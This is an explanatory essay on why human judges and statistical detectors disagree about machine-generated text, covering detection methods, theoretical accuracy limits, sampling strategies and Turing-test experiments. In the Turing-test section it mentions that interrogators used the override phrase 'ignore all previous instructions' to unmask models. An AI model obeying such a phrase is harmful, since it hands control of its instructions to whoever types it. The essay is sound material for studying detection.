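# Why human judges and statistical detectors disagree about machine-generated output

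## Two ways of telling machine output from human output

Computer programs can now write essays, hold conversations, copy a person's voice and produce convincing portraits of people who do not exist. Teachers, editors, social media companies and courts often want to know whether a text, recording or image came from a human or from such a program, called a generator. There are two common ways to find out from the item itself. A person, called a judge, can examine it and say where it seems to come from, or a program called a detector can give it a score or label for how likely it is to be machine-made.

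Judges and detectors often disagree. Readers find nothing odd in passages that a simple statistical program classifies almost without error, and detectors flag essays that students wrote unaided. The disagreement comes partly from the people and the programs and partly from the material, since some human and machine outputs are too similar for any judge or detector to separate reliably. The distinguishability of the material is how well the best possible rule could tell human output from machine output.

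### The imitation test

The idea of testing a machine by its ability to pass for a person goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the man. The interrogator may ask anything, and the answers are typed so that the players can't be identified by voice. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and it succeeds if the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

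Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Later experimenters mostly dropped the man and the woman and had the interrogator tell a machine from a human, which people now call the Turing test. An imitation test is any test in which a machine succeeds if judges cannot tell it from a human. Because the machine is judged on its likeness to a human, skill can count against it. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and then gives 105,621, which is 100 too low.

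In interactive judgement, the judge can ask questions, follow up on an odd answer, and replace a dull line of questioning with a better one. Much of the research on machine-made material instead uses passive judgement, in which the judge receives a finished text, recording or image and cannot ask questions. Detectors usually work under the same restriction. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes text detection as Turing's game played backward, because the detector has to infer the process that produced a text from its words alone.

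### How detectors work

Most detectors are either classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, or programs that score how predictable a text is to a language model. To build a classifier, a developer gathers texts known to be written by humans or machines and trains a model to predict which is which. The model can use a short list of features, such as sentence length and punctuation, or it can be a neural network that takes the words themselves as input. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019, for example, it further trained an existing model, RoBERTa, to distinguish GPT-2's text from human text.

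A classifier learns whatever differences separate its training examples, and these may have little to do with authorship. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) points out that ChatGPT tended to write longer answers than people did to the same prompts, so a classifier whose developer did not control for length tends to label long human texts as machine-made. A difference between the material a detector was trained on and the material it is used on is called distribution shift. New topics, writers and generators can all lower a classifier's accuracy in this way.

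Predictability methods need no labelled examples. They use the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number for a whole text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as if the model had faced 20 equally likely words at every step. (Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Generators mostly choose words that a language model considers highly probable, so their output tends to have low perplexity, and a detector can flag any text below some threshold. But people write predictable prose too. Schnell gives the examples of second-language writers, who may use a narrower vocabulary, and technical fields with standard formulations.

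There is a further problem with raw probability: a text on an unusual subject will surprise a language model whoever wrote it. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, dealt with this by comparing each text with slightly altered versions of itself. Their method has three steps:

1. A separate model blanks out short spans of the passage, about 15 per cent of the words, and fills the gaps with alternatives. In the main experiment it made 100 such rewrites.
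2. The suspected generator computes the log probability of the original and of every rewrite.
3. The detector subtracts the average for the rewrites from the figure for the original, divides by the spread among the rewrites, and flags the passage if the result is large.

The method assumes that a generator's wording is already close to the most probable available, so almost any small change makes the passage less probable. Changes to human wording may move the probability either way. Machine text therefore sits near a local peak in probability, where the curvature is negative, and human text tends not to. On news articles by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, the method achieved an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1). GPT-NeoX is now far behind the leading generators. The method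 also works best with access to the generator's own probabilities, which ChatGPT did not offer at the time. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) later reduced the computation needed by using the probability of each word given the words before it, instead of the probabilities of whole rewritten passages.

Researchers have also asked general-purpose language models whether a human or a machine wrote a given text. These models were not designed as detectors, and their mistakes can be very different from a classifier's.

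### Accuracy, lean and misreading

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. If half of the items are machine-made, guessing gives 50 per cent. Accuracy combines success at recognising machine-made items with success at recognising human-made ones, and the two often matter for different reasons. The true positive rate is the share of machine-made items that the judge or detector identifies correctly. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items wrongly called machine-made. If machine-made items are rare, even a false positive rate of 5 per cent can mean that most of the items called machine-made are human-made.

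A detector that produces scores has no single true or false positive rate, because both rates depend on the threshold above which an item counts as machine-made. Lowering the threshold catches more machine-made items but also flags more human-made ones. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it equals the probability that the detector scores a random machine-made item as more machine-like than a random human-made one. A detector with a high AUC may still be of little use to, say, a university that will tolerate falsely flagging only one in a hundred human-written items.

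A judge who sees one human item and one machine item side by side, as in Turing's game, makes the same comparison that defines AUC. The same judge therefore tends to be more accurate on pairs than on single items, so the two accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

A judge may be inaccurate because they see no difference and guess, because they see a difference but lean towards answering "human", or because they see a difference but attribute it to the wrong source. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates these cases with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The criterion, c, measures the lean and is minus half the sum of the same two terms. A judge who cannot see any difference has a d′ of 0, and one with a d′ of 1 and no lean gets about 69 per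 cent right.

People who judged videos in *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) were right 62 per cent of the time. Their average d′ of 0.66 and criterion of 0.02 show that they had some ability to tell the two kinds of video apart and, as a group, almost no bias toward either answer. Language models can be far more biased. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96 per cent of the generated portraits but got only 32 per cent of the real photographs right, because it labelled most images as AI. Human observers scored about 85 per cent on both. Measuring discrimination and bias separately also helps in judging whether training works, since a course full of fakes might only make people more suspicious. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts who took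 a course with 50 generated images and 7 real ones gained 0.36 in d′, with no statistically significant change in bias.

A judge who reliably scores below chance on a balanced set, where half the items are machine-made, is misreading the evidence. Bias towards one answer cannot explain the low score, because someone who answers "human" every time still scores 50 per cent. A judge who consistently scores 40 per cent would score 60 by reversing every verdict, and so must be picking up real information and interpreting it backwards. This reasoning does not hold for unbalanced sets. If four fifths of the items are machine-made, a judge who always answers "human" scores 20 per cent without misreading anything.

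Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found both leaning and misreading in one pilot experiment. Four commercial language models classified German chat messages as human or AI. Students had written some of the messages, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the rest. None of the four models labelled more than 16 per cent of the AI messages as AI, so their labels made them look equally poor at detection, but their confidence ratings differed. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings gave an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, which means that it ranked the messages fairly well but leaned heavily towards "human". GPT-5.4-mini's ratings gave an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, which means that it tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI than the AI messages. Laubrock argues that leaning cannot produce this reversed ranking, because it shifts all verdicts alike.

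In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) traced one such reversal to its cause. They paired human and machine answers to questions about short social stories, then asked 3,824 people and two language models to pick out either the machine's answer or the human's. GPT-4 reached a d′ of 0.79 when asked for the machine's answer and −1.11 when asked for the human's. The machine answers, which GPT-4 had written, were longer than the human ones. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer in both tasks, so it was usually right when asked for the machine's answer and wrong when asked for the human's.

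### The smallest possible error

Even a judge with no lean and no false beliefs will make mistakes if human and machine outputs overlap. Schnell sets out the standard calculation. Suppose that each text comes from a human or a machine with equal chances, and that an ideal detector has the exact probability of every possible text x under each source, P_H(x) and P_M(x). Its best rule is to name whichever source makes the text more probable. It then errs only when the less probable source was the real one, so each text contributes ½ × min{P_H(x), P_M(x)} to the average error. Summing over all texts gives

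smallest average error = ½ × Σ min{P_H(x), P_M(x)}

For any two numbers, min{a, b} = ½(a + b − |a − b|), and the probabilities under each source add up to 1. The sum on the right is therefore 1 − ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_M(x)|. The quantity ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_M(x)| is the total variation (TV) between the two distributions, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. Hence

smallest average error = ½(1 − TV), and highest accuracy = ½(1 + TV)

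If the total variation between human and machine text is 0.2, nobody can average more than 60 per cent accuracy in telling them apart. Perfect accuracy requires a total variation of 1, which means that the machine could not produce any text a person might write.

The limit holds for people as well as programs. A reader who judges a text by impression is also applying a rule that turns texts into answers, even if nobody could write the rule down and it changes from day to day. That rule may not be close to the best possible one. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, notes that if any classifier reaches accuracy a on a balanced set, the total variation between the two distributions must be at least 2a − 1, so 70 per cent accuracy implies at least 0.4. Poor accuracy doesn't show that the distributions are close, because the classifier or human judge may be poor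 at telling them apart.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives an idea of how far below the limit people can fall. The researchers trained a simple classifier on twelve features that human and machine judges had mentioned when explaining their choices, including length, typing errors, punctuation and redundancy. It picked the right member of the pair 98 per cent of the time for GPT-4's answers and 93 per cent for GPT-5's. People's d′ fell from 1.36 for GPT-4 to 0.77 for GPT-5 when they looked for the machine's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they looked for the human's. They still gave weight to length, although GPT-5's answers no longer differed from people's in length, and made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which did differ. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled pairs, while each person judged a single pair. But GPT-5, which also had no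 labelled pairs to learn from, reached a d′ of about 2 in both tasks.

The formula assumes one human distribution and one machine distribution, but there are many of each. A schoolchild, a lawyer and a novelist write differently, and a generator's output changes with its version and instructions. A total variation distance therefore holds only for particular writers and generators on a particular task.

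### Better questions and longer texts

The limit also depends on the kind of evidence, so someone who can change the evidence can raise it. An interrogator's strategy is a rule for choosing each question based on the answers so far. Each strategy produces one distribution of conversations with a human and another with a machine. Schnell applies the same formula to these distributions and gets a smallest achievable error of ½(1 − TV*), where TV* is the largest total variation any permitted strategy can produce (strictly, the least upper bound). Suppose that finished essays from the two sources have a total variation of 0.2, which limits accuracy to 60 per cent. If some question draws a certain kind of reply from 90 per cent of machines and 30 per cent of people, that reply alone gives a total variation of 0.6 and allows 80 per cent accuracy, though an unskilled interrogator may never find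 that question. The best adaptive strategy is at least as good as the best fixed list of questions, because an interrogator who can adapt can still use a fixed list.

The amount of text also affects the evidence, and two theoretical papers from 2023 seem at first to contradict each other about how. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved that no detector can exceed an AUC of ½ + TV − TV²/2. If the total variation (TV) is 0.2, the maximum AUC is 0.68. Catching 90 per cent of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent requires a total variation of at least 0.89. They argued that as language models improve, their output will come closer to human text and be harder to detect reliably. As evidence, they estimated the distance between human web text and the output of GPT-2 models of four sizes, and found that the output of larger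 models was closer to human text at every length. They merged the vocabulary into five groups of tokens to make the estimate feasible.

That measure is crude and the models are old, and more capable generators may not always write more like humans. Mitchell and colleagues observed that their detector kept a high AUC on the largest models then public. They suggested that training on human feedback might weaken the link between capability and similarity to human writing, because it rewards preferred answers over faithful imitation. The drop from 98 to 93 per cent between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the story experiment does fit the prediction, though the machine and human stories still differ widely.

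In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) studied detectors that receive several samples from the same source. If the distributions of human and machine text differ at all, the total variation between collections of n independent samples approaches 1 as n grows. If the total variation for a single sample is δ, reaching a given AUC takes on the order of 1/δ² samples. In one test, on human texts and GPT-2's continuations of them, the AUC of a simple word-based classifier rose from 0.73 with one sample to 0.97 with two. Sentences from one essay are not independent, which raises the number required, and the argument fails if the material has more than one author.

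The results are compatible because Sadasivan and colleagues consider a fixed amount of text as the generator improves, while Chakraborty and colleagues consider a growing amount of text from a fixed generator. Under the 1/δ² rule, if a better generator halves the distance, a detector needs about four times as much text to do as well as before. Extra text helps unless the distance is exactly zero.

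A single word is enough to show the effect. Suppose it appears on average once per 1,000 words in human text and twice per 1,000 in machine text, and that its occurrences follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. A 200-word passage then contains the word 0.2 times on average if a human wrote it and 0.4 times if a machine did. The best rule is to answer "machine" whenever the word appears. The word is absent from 82 per cent of human passages and present in 33 per cent of machine passages, so the average accuracy is about 57 per cent. As texts get longer, the best cut-off rises above one occurrence and accuracy improves.

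| Length in words | Expected count, human / machine | Answer "machine" at | Human texts right | Machine texts right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 1 or more | 82% | 33% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 2 / 4 | 3 or more | 68% | 76% | 72% |
| 9,000 | 9 / 18 | 13 or more | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| 20,000 | 20 / 40 | 29 or more | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The total variation distance for a 200-word passage is about 0.15 here, so counting this one word begins to work well at roughly 45 passages (1/0.15²), or 9,000 words.

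Few judges see 20,000 words from one source, but a short passage can supply the same amount of evidence if many features differ slightly. Suppose a hundred different words each have the same human and machine rates as the word in the example, and each occurs independently of the others. A 200-word passage will then contain about 20 of them in total if a human wrote it and about 40 if a machine did. These are the same counts expected for one word in 20,000 words of text, so a program that adds them up will again be right about 97 per cent of the time. If the hundred words always appeared together, counting all of them would reveal little more than counting one. When they are largely independent, a detector can tell machine passages from human ones even if no single word would strike a reader as unusual.

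## GPT-2 text: the sampling method that fooled readers most was the easiest for a classifier

Text that fools people can still be easy for a classifier to identify. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) generated GPT-2 text in three ways that differed only in how each word was chosen from the model's predictions. The method that fooled trained readers most often also produced the text that a classifier identified most easily. GPT-2 is long obsolete, but the experiment shows that changing the sampling method alone can make text harder for people to detect and easier for a classifier.

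### From probabilities to words

GPT-2 gives each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure, called a decoding strategy, chooses one token and adds it to the text. The model then predicts again from the longer text.

Always choosing the most probable token works badly. When Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried it with GPT-2 Large, 74 per cent of the passages got stuck repeating a phrase. Programs therefore usually draw each token at random, with the probabilities as weights. Ippolito and colleagues compared three versions of this:

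- **Untruncated sampling** draws from the whole vocabulary.
- **Top-k sampling** keeps the k most probable tokens (40 in this experiment), sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
- **Nucleus sampling**, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (0.96 here), and then scales up in the same way.

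In untruncated sampling, tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, each very improbable, can add up to a noticeable share of the probability. If they hold 2 per cent at every step, a passage of 192 tokens will contain about four of them on average and has a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one. A single bad choice can also spoil what follows, because the model bases its later predictions on it. In Holtzman and colleagues' study, one untruncated passage about stranded whales included a made-up animal called the "umidauda". Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn could really occur in that position.

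Top-k sampling with k set to 40 always keeps the 40 most likely tokens, while the number that nucleus sampling keeps varies with the context. After "the United States of", almost all the probability falls on one token, so nucleus sampling may keep only that one, while top-k also keeps 39 poor alternatives. After "she opened the", hundreds of nouns are reasonable, and nucleus sampling can keep hundreds of them. Top-k still keeps only 40 tokens, so it removes many suitable rare words along with the unsuitable ones. If those 40 hold 60 per cent of the probability, rescaling their probabilities to sum to one makes each 1.67 times as likely as before.

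Perplexity shows the effect on whole passages. Holtzman and colleagues found that human web text had a perplexity of 12.4 under GPT-2 Large. The model's own text scored 22.7 with untruncated sampling, 13.1 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, and 6.9 with top-k at k = 40. Untruncated text was less predictable to the model than human writing, while top-k text was much more predictable.

### The experiment

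Ippolito and colleagues also used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They took their human passages from the same kind of web pages as GPT-2's training text, so that a classifier could not succeed just by recognising a genre. For each sampling method, they paired 250,000 machine passages with 250,000 human ones for training. Removing passages shorter than 192 tokens left between 200,000 and 220,000 of each. They trained a separate classifier for each condition by fine-tuning BERT, a language model designed to analyse text.

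The researchers generated some versions of the machine passages from a first word taken from human text, which they called priming. This matters for top-k because, without priming, every passage must begin with one of the same 40 tokens. On passages only two tokens long, the top-k classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time without priming and about 65 per cent with it. The comparison with people used primed passages.

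The human judges saw 300 passages, half of them human and the rest split evenly among the three sampling methods. They read the first 16 tokens, gave a verdict, and then revised it as the passage grew in steps to 192 tokens. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were right only about half the time, even on full passages, and over 70 per cent of their "definitely" verdicts were "definitely human". The researchers then talked 22 university students through ten examples and gave them the same task. The students were right 71 per cent of the time on full passages. The ten examples may not explain the whole improvement, because the students also seem to have paid more attention. They passed 92 per cent of the check questions that told them which answer to give, compared with 83 per cent for the crowd workers.

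The results for primed passages of 192 tokens were:

| Sampling method | Classifier accuracy | Classifier AUC | Trained students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 40) | 88% | 0.99 | 64% |
| Nucleus (p = 0.96) | 81% | 0.89 | 77% |
| Untruncated | 79% | 0.92 | 71% |

The classifier led the students by 24 percentage points on top-k text, but by only 4 on nucleus text and 8 on untruncated text, so the inversion comes mainly from top-k. The accuracy rankings are not exact opposites, because the students did best on nucleus text, which ranked second for the classifiers. Ranking the classifiers by AUC would complete the reversal, but this is weak evidence because the students gave only 74 to 87 verdicts on the machine passages from each method, too few to be confident about differences of six or seven points. The students had also seen ten examples, while each classifier had learned from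 about 400,000.

### Blunders and word counts

The students often caught machine text by its mistakes. One passage generated with nucleus sampling described Atlanta as the "information hub of the nation's capital". The students labelled it correctly, but the classifier did not. A fluent top-k passage about the growth of art academies fooled the students but not the classifier. The students also mistook some human passages for machine text because converting the web pages had damaged the formatting.

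Cutting off rare words prevents many of the blunders that people notice, but it also changes how often the remaining words appear. With top-k, 500 common tokens made up 80 per cent of first tokens. In human writing and text from the other two methods, that share was spread across at least 1,100 tokens. A reader is unlikely to notice this in a single passage, but a classifier can add up the small excesses. A classifier that counted tokens and ignored their order was right 79 per cent of the time on top-k text, compared with 60 per cent on nucleus text and 59 per cent on untruncated text. Word frequencies thus explain much of what set top-k apart, but less of BERT's success on the other two methods, where BERT did about 20 points better than the counting classifier.

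Two randomly chosen students agreed on only 59 per cent of passages, while students and classifiers agreed on 61 to 70 per cent, depending on the classifier. The classifiers agreed with the students more often mainly because they were right more often, which does not mean that they judged text the way people do. Two judges who are each right 71 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on 0.71² + 0.29², or 59 per cent, of passages. If one of them is replaced by a classifier that is right 81 per cent of the time, agreement rises to about 63 per cent. The observed figures are roughly what unrelated mistakes would produce.

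Ippolito and colleagues noted that their best judges were right at least 85 per cent of the time, and suggested that people can do very well at this task. The evidence for that is thin, because every student above 85 per cent had judged 14 passages or fewer. Among those who judged at least 25, the best were right 82 to 85 per cent of the time, which is still well above the group's average and similar to the classifiers' accuracy.

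The classifiers did not always generalise to other sampling methods. The one trained on top-k text was right 90 per cent of the time on new top-k passages, but only 57 per cent on nucleus text and 43.8 per cent on untruncated text. The last figure is below chance. The classifier had probably learned to treat rare words as a sign of human writing, and untruncated text contains slightly more of them than human text does. Training on nucleus text generalised much better, giving 78 to 81 per cent accuracy on all three methods.

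Later detectors have the same problem. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) generated text from Llama-3.2-3B with 37 settings. Detectors with an AUC near 0.99 on some settings fell to 0.01 on others, where they almost always rated human text as more machine-like than the generated text. Raising the temperature makes improbable tokens more likely, which misleads detectors that look for predictable text. At a temperature of 1.2, the average perplexity was about 7,000, compared with 14 for human text, and much of the output was nonsense that a person would spot at once. In *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026), detectors also became less accurate as k, p or temperature rose, and their rankings could reverse above a temperature of 1.2.

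### Combining ratings and likelihood

A year before Ippolito and colleagues' study, *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) proposed HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), a score that accounts for both blunders and distorted word choice. It estimates twice the smallest possible error in telling human text from machine text, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance between them. Scores run from 0 for completely distinguishable text to 1 for indistinguishable text.

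The ideal detector would compare a text's probability under the model, which a program can calculate, with its probability in human writing, which nobody knows. As a substitute for the unknown figure, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowd workers to rate how typical each sentence was and took the average. For Reddit comments, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence really occurred. The score is then

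HUSE = 2 × error rate of a classifier that sees only [log p_model(text) / length, average typicality rating]

The classifier predicts the source of each sentence from the 16 other sentences closest to it on these two measures. Doing the same calculation with the ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. A diversity score, HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q, falls when the model's probabilities reveal differences that don't show up in the ratings.

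Hashimoto and colleagues tested a program that wrote headlines for news stories, using 100 human and 100 machine headlines. Lowering its temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 favoured probable words, much as top-k does. The accuracy of a classifier using only crowd workers' ratings fell from 71 to 54 per cent (HUSE-Q rose from 0.58 to 0.92). But the accuracy of a classifier that also used the program's probability for each headline rose from about 74 to 87 per cent (HUSE fell from 0.53 to 0.26). In one case, crowd workers gave the same rating to a machine headline and to the human headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office". The program would almost never have written the human one, because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to a team's president and general manager.

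Human ratings and likelihood can each be misleading when used alone. A program that copies sentences from its training data, or gives the same good answer every time, will get excellent ratings. Likelihood, in turn, can barely change when a model starts producing text that readers would reject. If a good model is altered so that half of its outputs are gibberish, it still gives every good sentence at least half the probability it did before, so its perplexity on human sentences of 20 tokens rises by at most 3.5 per cent.

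HUSE can understate how detectable machine text is. Holtzman and colleagues reported HUSE scores for GPT-2 Large of 0.19 with top-k sampling at k = 40 and 0.97 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95. A score of 0.97 implies that a classifier would be right about 52 per cent of the time, but Ippolito and colleagues' classifier reached 81 per cent on very similar text. Crowd workers' ratings are only a rough guide to how probable a long passage is in human writing, so a high HUSE score cannot rule out a difference between machine and human text.

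Holtzman and colleagues also had to mix some untruncated probability back into both methods, because otherwise the scores were close to zero. Truncation gives a probability of zero to any passage that contains an excluded token, and human passages contain many. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) counted these tokens using five open models. About 8 per cent of the tokens in human text were outside the model's top 50, or about 15 in a passage of 192 tokens, and 18 per cent were outside the top 10. In a separate analysis of GPT-2 models, truncating to the top 10 excluded 42 per cent of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but 12 per cent of those in function words.

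### Does the trade-off persist?

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that people rated sentences higher as their likelihood rose, but gave lower ratings to the most likely sentences, a pattern it calls the likelihood trap. Garcés Arias and colleagues found almost no relation between the quality ratings of 300 texts and how machine-like a classifier scored them. Beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences, produced the most detectable and lowest-rated text.

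Developers now also train models on human preferences, by collecting people's choices between answers and making the preferred kind more likely. Detectors flag the resulting text more often than text from the same models before this later training, as *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, give a general reason to expect a gap. Suppose that a model already gives each answer y exactly as often as people do. Ideal preference training changes its probabilities to

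p_new(y) ∝ p_human(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) measures how much people like the answer and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. The two distributions are the same only if people like every answer equally. If people give brief and thorough answers equally often, and r/β is higher by 1 for thorough ones, the trained model will be thorough 73 per cent of the time. Each answer could pass for a person's, but the mix is different.

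Yuan and colleagues tested this with answers that people had written and voted on at Reddit and Stack Exchange. For each collection, they trained one model with all answers weighted equally and another with popular answers weighted more heavily. Favouring popular answers always made the model worse at predicting new human answers. Favouring unpopular answers did too, as did all 40 random shuffles of the weights. The decline therefore comes from favouring some human answers over others, whether or not the favoured answers are popular. The study had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether readers would notice the growing statistical difference.

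Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, measured preference and detection for three versions of Llama-7B. On general instructions, a GPT-4-based program used in place of human judges preferred the original model's answers to a reference model's 1 per cent of the time. This rose to 9 per cent after fine-tuning on example answers and 21 per cent after preference training. The AUC of Fast-DetectGPT also rose, from 0.68 to 0.80 and then 0.91. The answers also became longer, which helps detectors. On technical questions whose answers often included code, the same detector's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.84, so the effect depends on the task.

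Predictions of what people prefer can even be used to detect machine text. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) used a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people will prefer. It tended to score text from preference-trained models above human text. Treating a high score as a sign of machine authorship gave an AUC of 0.93 on stories by GPT-4. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) computes a similar reward score by comparing an instruction-trained model with its version before that training.

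Other training can make model text harder for a classifier to detect. Yuan and colleagues began with models whose answers a classifier could separate from human ones with an AUC above 0.99. Fine-tuning the models on human answers, all weighted equally, made their output much harder to distinguish, while asking them to write like an ordinary forum user helped less. Readers also do not always prefer the text that is easiest to detect. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared passages by expert writers and language models. When the models worked from prompts alone, readers tended to dislike the passages that a detector scored as more machine-like. After the models were fine-tuned, readers had a weaker tendency to prefer those passages instead.

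## Turing test conversations judged live, from transcripts and by statistics

In a Turing test the judge can ask the writer anything, which the people who read GPT-2's passages could not do. The test also leaves a transcript, so other people and programs can judge the same conversation afterwards. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) ran detectors and language models on a recent set of transcripts. The live judges had picked out the human 55 per cent of the time, while a commercial detector did so 89 per cent of the time.

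### The three-party test

Those transcripts come from experiments reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which first appeared as a preprint in 2025. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, in side-by-side chat windows. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the machine's replies came after a short delay that depended on their length. After at most five minutes, the interrogator said which witness they thought was human, how confident they were and why. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four games as interrogator and four as the human witness. The median game had eight messages.

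Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts each. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt also described a character to play, an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and mostly replies in fewer than five words. They had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, and GPT-4o with the minimal prompt.

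A machine passed if interrogators did not choose it as the human significantly less than half the time. The table gives the share of games in which they chose the machine:

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
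| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Both models passed in both groups with the persona prompt. With the minimal prompt, they passed among the Prolific workers but not the undergraduates. Across all machines, the undergraduates were right in 61 per cent of games and the Prolific workers in 47 per cent. Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates could draw on what they shared with the human witnesses, such as campus slang and places to eat lunch.

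Under this criterion, a system can pass because the sample is small. The undergraduates chose LLaMa with the persona prompt as the human in 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true interrogator accuracy of about 45 to 64 per cent. ELIZA's poor results show that the interrogators could detect a crude machine, but not that they could detect a slight difference.

GPT-4.5's 73 per cent doesn't have this weakness, because it is well above half. But it also means that the interrogators were misreading the evidence, so GPT-4.5's conversations must have differed from those of the human witnesses. (Reversing their verdicts would not have helped them in practice, since they did not know which machine they faced, and reversed verdicts would have been right only 23 per cent of the time against ELIZA.)

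Jones and Bergen consider the objection that if judges pick a machine as the human more often than they pick real people, it has failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that some people also seem more human than others, so a person could beat most other witnesses too. This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 imitates people convincingly, but its output could still be easy to distinguish from human output by some other rule. Jones and Bergen also note that the human witnesses had no persona to play and might have done as well as GPT-4.5 with the same instructions.

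### What the interrogators asked and relied on

Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined they would, in only 12 per cent. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that a model's training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

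When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27 per cent), such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Verdicts tended to be more accurate when they rested on how a witness handled questions, or on a witness not knowing something that any AI would know. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, and they expected an AI to behave like the polite, knowledgeable assistants they knew. The persona prompt made GPT-4.5 unlike those assistants too.

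This may be why experience with chatbots gave the interrogators no consistent advantage. In the story experiment described earlier, by contrast, nobody had asked GPT-5 to disguise its style, and Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better than others at picking out its answers. Frequent users also gave more weight to punctuation and typing errors. But they were no better than others when asked to pick the human's answer.

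### Longer tests and newer models

People used to be better at telling machines from humans. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a single partner. They correctly identified the partner as human or bot in 68 per cent of all games, and in 60 per cent of games against a bot. Jones and Bergen report that interrogators identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time in earlier three-party tests of older language models.

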